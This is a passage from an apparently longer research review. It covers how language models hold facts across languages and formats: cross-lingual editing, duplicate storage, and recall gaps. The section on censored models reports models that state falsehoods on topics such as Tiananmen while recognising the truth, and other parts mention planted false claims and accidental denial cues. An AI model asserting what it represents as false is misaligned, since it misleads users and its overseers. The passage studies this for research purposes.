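After the edit, the model's answers changed in Spanish and Vietnamese as well as English, but hardly changed in Hungarian and Greek. Before the edit, the model ranked possible answers in Spanish and Vietnamese much as it did in English. Ifergan and colleagues found that edits transfer better between languages with the same script, but a shared script isn't enough, since Hungarian also uses the Latin alphabet.

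In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) edited the same fact to have one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English, and the model produced each answer in the language of its edit. They also used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and measured how much of each new answer the model reproduced.

| Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
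|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

The 44.4% probably doesn't reflect partial transfer from English to Chinese. With another method, PMET, the same model scored 42 to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the researchers edited. Those scores are probably close to what a model would get with no effective edit. Editing in both languages gave nearly the same scores as editing in each alone, so the two sets of edits hardly affected each other.

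Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tried to explain such failures. They edited Llama 3.1 8B in English with AlphaEdit. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, and 54 to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

Their explanation builds on the picture of an edit as a change to a lookup table. Let $r_1$ be the change that an English edit makes to the layer's output for an English question, and $r_2$ the change that an edit in the other language would have made for the same question in that language. If the two questions' keys overlap by a factor $\alpha$, the English edit delivers $\alpha r_1$ where $r_2$ is needed. The squared shortfall, relative to the size of $r_1$, is

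$$\frac{\|r_2 - \alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^{\perp}\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

Here $\gamma r_1$ is the part of $r_2$ along $r_1$, and $r_2^{\perp}$ is the part perpendicular to $r_1$. The first term measures whether the edit arrives with the right strength, and the second measures how much of the needed change lies in a direction the English edit can't supply.

With ROME, the overlap $\alpha$ was 0.21 for German and 0.015 for Urdu. Verma and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give similar activations to the same fact in different languages, which raised the overlap to 0.86 for German and 0.52 for Urdu. The part at right angles stayed at roughly 0.9 times the length of $r_1$. Success rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu but fell from 73% to 61% in German, so greater overlap alone didn't solve the problem.

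The orthogonal part is weak evidence of separate beliefs. An edit pushes the model towards a particular word, and the Urdu word differs from the English one, so $r_1$ and $r_2$ could point in different directions even if the model used one stored fact for both languages. The measured gap also correlated only weakly (rank correlation 0.11 to 0.22) with how far the English edit fell short of a native one. Verma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out shared representations.

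Knowledge learned through ordinary fine-tuning can also fail to transfer between languages. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions and answers about an invented future, such as how people track their health in 2048. After training in English, the model answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. When the researchers taught it one answer in English and a conflicting one in Turkmen, it tended to give the English answer in other languages, including 90% of the time in Danish. Across 70 such pairings, models generally favoured the answer from the language with more pretraining data, even though neither answer was better supported.

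The same study trained models on false answers to common-sense questions, for example that water turns to steam when it freezes. After one pass through the data, GPT-4o-mini still answered about 40% of the questions correctly in English but only about 5% in Turkmen. Existing knowledge therefore seems to survive contradictory training better in languages that the model handles well.

The claims that Slocum and colleagues planted in English carried over fully to four other languages. All four are more common in training data than Zulu or Turkmen, and thousands of varied documents probably spread a claim further than 100 short answers do. Edits can also spread across languages, depending on the method. In *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025), edits made with a method called LangEdit could reach languages not used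 in the edits. A failure to transfer is therefore evidence about how the fact was taught as much as about how the model stores it.

### Two copies of the same fact

Howe and Wingate's artificial languages show how duplicate storage can arise. Howe and Wingate made $c$ versions of ordinary text with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens by renumbering token $t$ as $jV + t$ in version $j$, counting versions from zero. The versions have identical grammar and content, but the model starts with no sign that token 5 in version 0 corresponds to token $V + 5$ in version 1.

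Besides needing more data, these models ran short of capacity. Even after a million training steps, their loss levelled off higher than that of a model with one version, and it rose with the number of versions. Adding a second version made of random tokens did not raise the loss on English, but adding Russian text did, which suggests that the model was using capacity to learn a second set of patterns.

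A shared solution exists, but training didn't reach it from an ordinary random start. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting values, the penalty disappeared, even though training could have made those values diverge.

To help the models merge what they had learned from different versions of the text, Howe and Wingate included passages that appeared twice, in two different versions. The models learned to translate these almost perfectly, but this usually did little to improve their predictions on ordinary text. In a model with about a billion parameters and eight versions, predictions improved only when half the training data consisted of such pairs. With two versions, more pairs made the predictions slightly worse. A model can therefore learn to convert one version into another without merging what it has learned from them. A penalty for giving matching passages different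 activations removed about 83% of the extra prediction error with six or eight versions, but none of it with two. The researchers don't know why more versions make merging easier.

Something similar may happen with real facts in many languages. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models on the same facts in 12 languages. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on the kind of question used in training, but other methods improved consistency between languages more.

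Howe and Wingate's experiments show that a model can store the same knowledge twice. They don't show opposed beliefs, and they didn't test whether later training can change one copy and miss the other. Real languages also share names, numbers and some words, which should help a model connect them. But small models trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia behaved much as if the two languages shared no tokens, at least early in training. Howe and Wingate don't claim that this continues in larger models.

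### Facts that appear in an article but not in an answer

Formats can interfere with each other, as languages can. Howe and Wingate trained a model with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. Trained on biographies alone, it completed 83.8% of the facts in a biography. When they added questions and answers about the same facts, that share fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was nearly 100%. Using separate tokens for the two formats raised the biography score to 51.5%, so some of the loss came from interference between the formats.

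Much larger released models tend to fail in the opposite way. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks after reading the part of the article that leads up to the fact. One task asks the model to continue the text, and the other asks it a question. They count a fact as known only if the model passes four questions without the article. For one fact, these ask where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band first played at the Boardwalk club, each in two wordings. Passing means that more than half of the gradable answers are correct.

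By these standards, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33% without step-by-step reasoning. The definitions account for part of this gap. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, whatever the format. It would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time and all four questions 66% of the time, a gap of 33 points even though the format made no difference. In practice the results aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller. On questions that follow the order of the article, GPT-5 still recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

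The article's content may matter more than its format, because one of the encoding tasks is itself a question. The preceding text, about 100 words, gives the model many clues. Changes in wording had no significant effect overall, but the direction of the question did. GPT-5's recall fell from 82.9% to 74% when the question reversed the article's order. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. Lucille similarly couldn't name Gretl but recognised the name when someone suggested it.

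These failures can look like contradictions. Fewer than 5% of responses were too vague or incomplete to grade, so a model that failed a question usually gave a specific wrong answer. It might write "Oasis" when continuing the article and name another band when asked. The other name could be a guess rather than a stored conflicting belief. If it were a stored belief, the same wrong answer should appear in most of the eight samples and under both wordings.

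Reasoning is another way to tell the two apart. By reasoning, models designed to do so recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. More reasoning didn't reliably help Slocum and colleagues' models return to the truth, perhaps because a planted answer had replaced the true one and there was no missing answer to search for.

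### Topics on which a model denies what it knows

Censored models come closer to asserting what they represent as false. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models from Chinese developers, mainly two from the Qwen3 family, on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. These models often refuse to answer or make false statements, but they occasionally answer correctly. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions and kept those with the least accurate answers, so the results don't show how often the models mislead people overall. The final test had 90 questions and over 1,500 facts, taken from another model's answers and checked with a third model.

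They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. None of these examples concerned the censored subjects, so the model must already have had the additional facts.

The models could also recognise falsehoods in their own answers. When the researchers presented these answers as another model's work, the censored model identified falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model. Truth probes trained on unrelated statements worked nearly as well for the smaller model, but less well for the larger one. Both examples in each of the probes' training pairs contained the same true statement, and they differed only in whether the user had asked for accurate or false information. The probes may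 therefore detect an intention to mislead as well as falsehood, but either signal would distinguish these models from ones that are simply mistaken.

In the terms of the cake example, these models switch by task, because they assert a claim when answering a question but reject it when judging an answer. They also resemble Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models, which gave false answers but preferred the truth in multiple-choice questions. This compares only their behaviour, because nobody outside the companies knows how these models learned to answer this way.

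Casademunt and colleagues attribute the false answers to deliberate censorship training, and refusals on political topics fit this explanation well. But pretraining text contains both official Chinese accounts and foreign ones, and a model that learned both could give either without being trained to suppress the truth. A Llama model trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 stated far fewer falsehoods than R1. This result fits both explanations, because Llama differs from R1 in its pretraining as well as in its later training.

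### Accidental cues in the training data

A developer can also accidentally teach a model to deny the truth. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They then tried different wordings of another true sum, 20 times each.

| Question | Answers of "no" |
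|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is the statement 2+5=7 true? | 90% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it the case that 2+5=7? | 0% |

Hofweber and colleagues proposed measuring a model's credence with questions that begin "Is it the case that". Here that wording would give a credence near 1, while "Is it correct that" would give a credence near 0. Some wordings probably trigger a habit of contradicting the user, and the model then completes the arithmetic correctly. It would be absurd to conclude from the different credences that the model has two beliefs about the sum.

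Murray and colleagues couldn't trace Haiku's habit to its source because Anthropic hasn't released the training data. They turned to Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has published its post-training data. Tülu 3 sometimes denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its fine-tuning data includes about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with an answer that rejects the false premise. The model seems to have learned to reject questions of that form, whether or not the premise is false.

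To test this, the researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing them, or adding similar questions with true premises, made the models reject fewer true facts, while all the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. The cue was also quite specific, since placing other exchanges before the question made false denials less common, even when those exchanges contained denials. A cue in the data also controls harmful behaviour in conditional misalignment, but nobody had planted the one found here.

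One of Tülu 3's harmless habits can be linked to its training data even more directly. The model tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in 93% of the matching training examples. When the researchers varied the share of examples with the phrase, the model's rate of using it also changed, as frequency matching predicts, and the model never used it when no examples included it.

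### Working back from answers to causes

A released model can be shown to have a piece of information if it answers correctly more often than guessing would allow and the prompt doesn't supply the answer. Asking questions repeatedly in random order can also show that its answers depend on the language, the format or the topic. A failure to answer is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the information, because another prompt might have succeeded.

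A model's answers alone rarely show why its knowledge is tied to a language, format or topic. If a model knows a fact in English and Persian, it may have transferred the fact from one language to the other or learned it from text in both. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) separated these possibilities by continuing a model's pretraining on data that contained nothing in Persian about the subjects of the test. Any knowledge of them in Persian then had to come from English. The study reported a transfer score of 39.9% but concluded that transfer was limited at most, partly because accuracy on one group of facts fell below the study's 26% floor.
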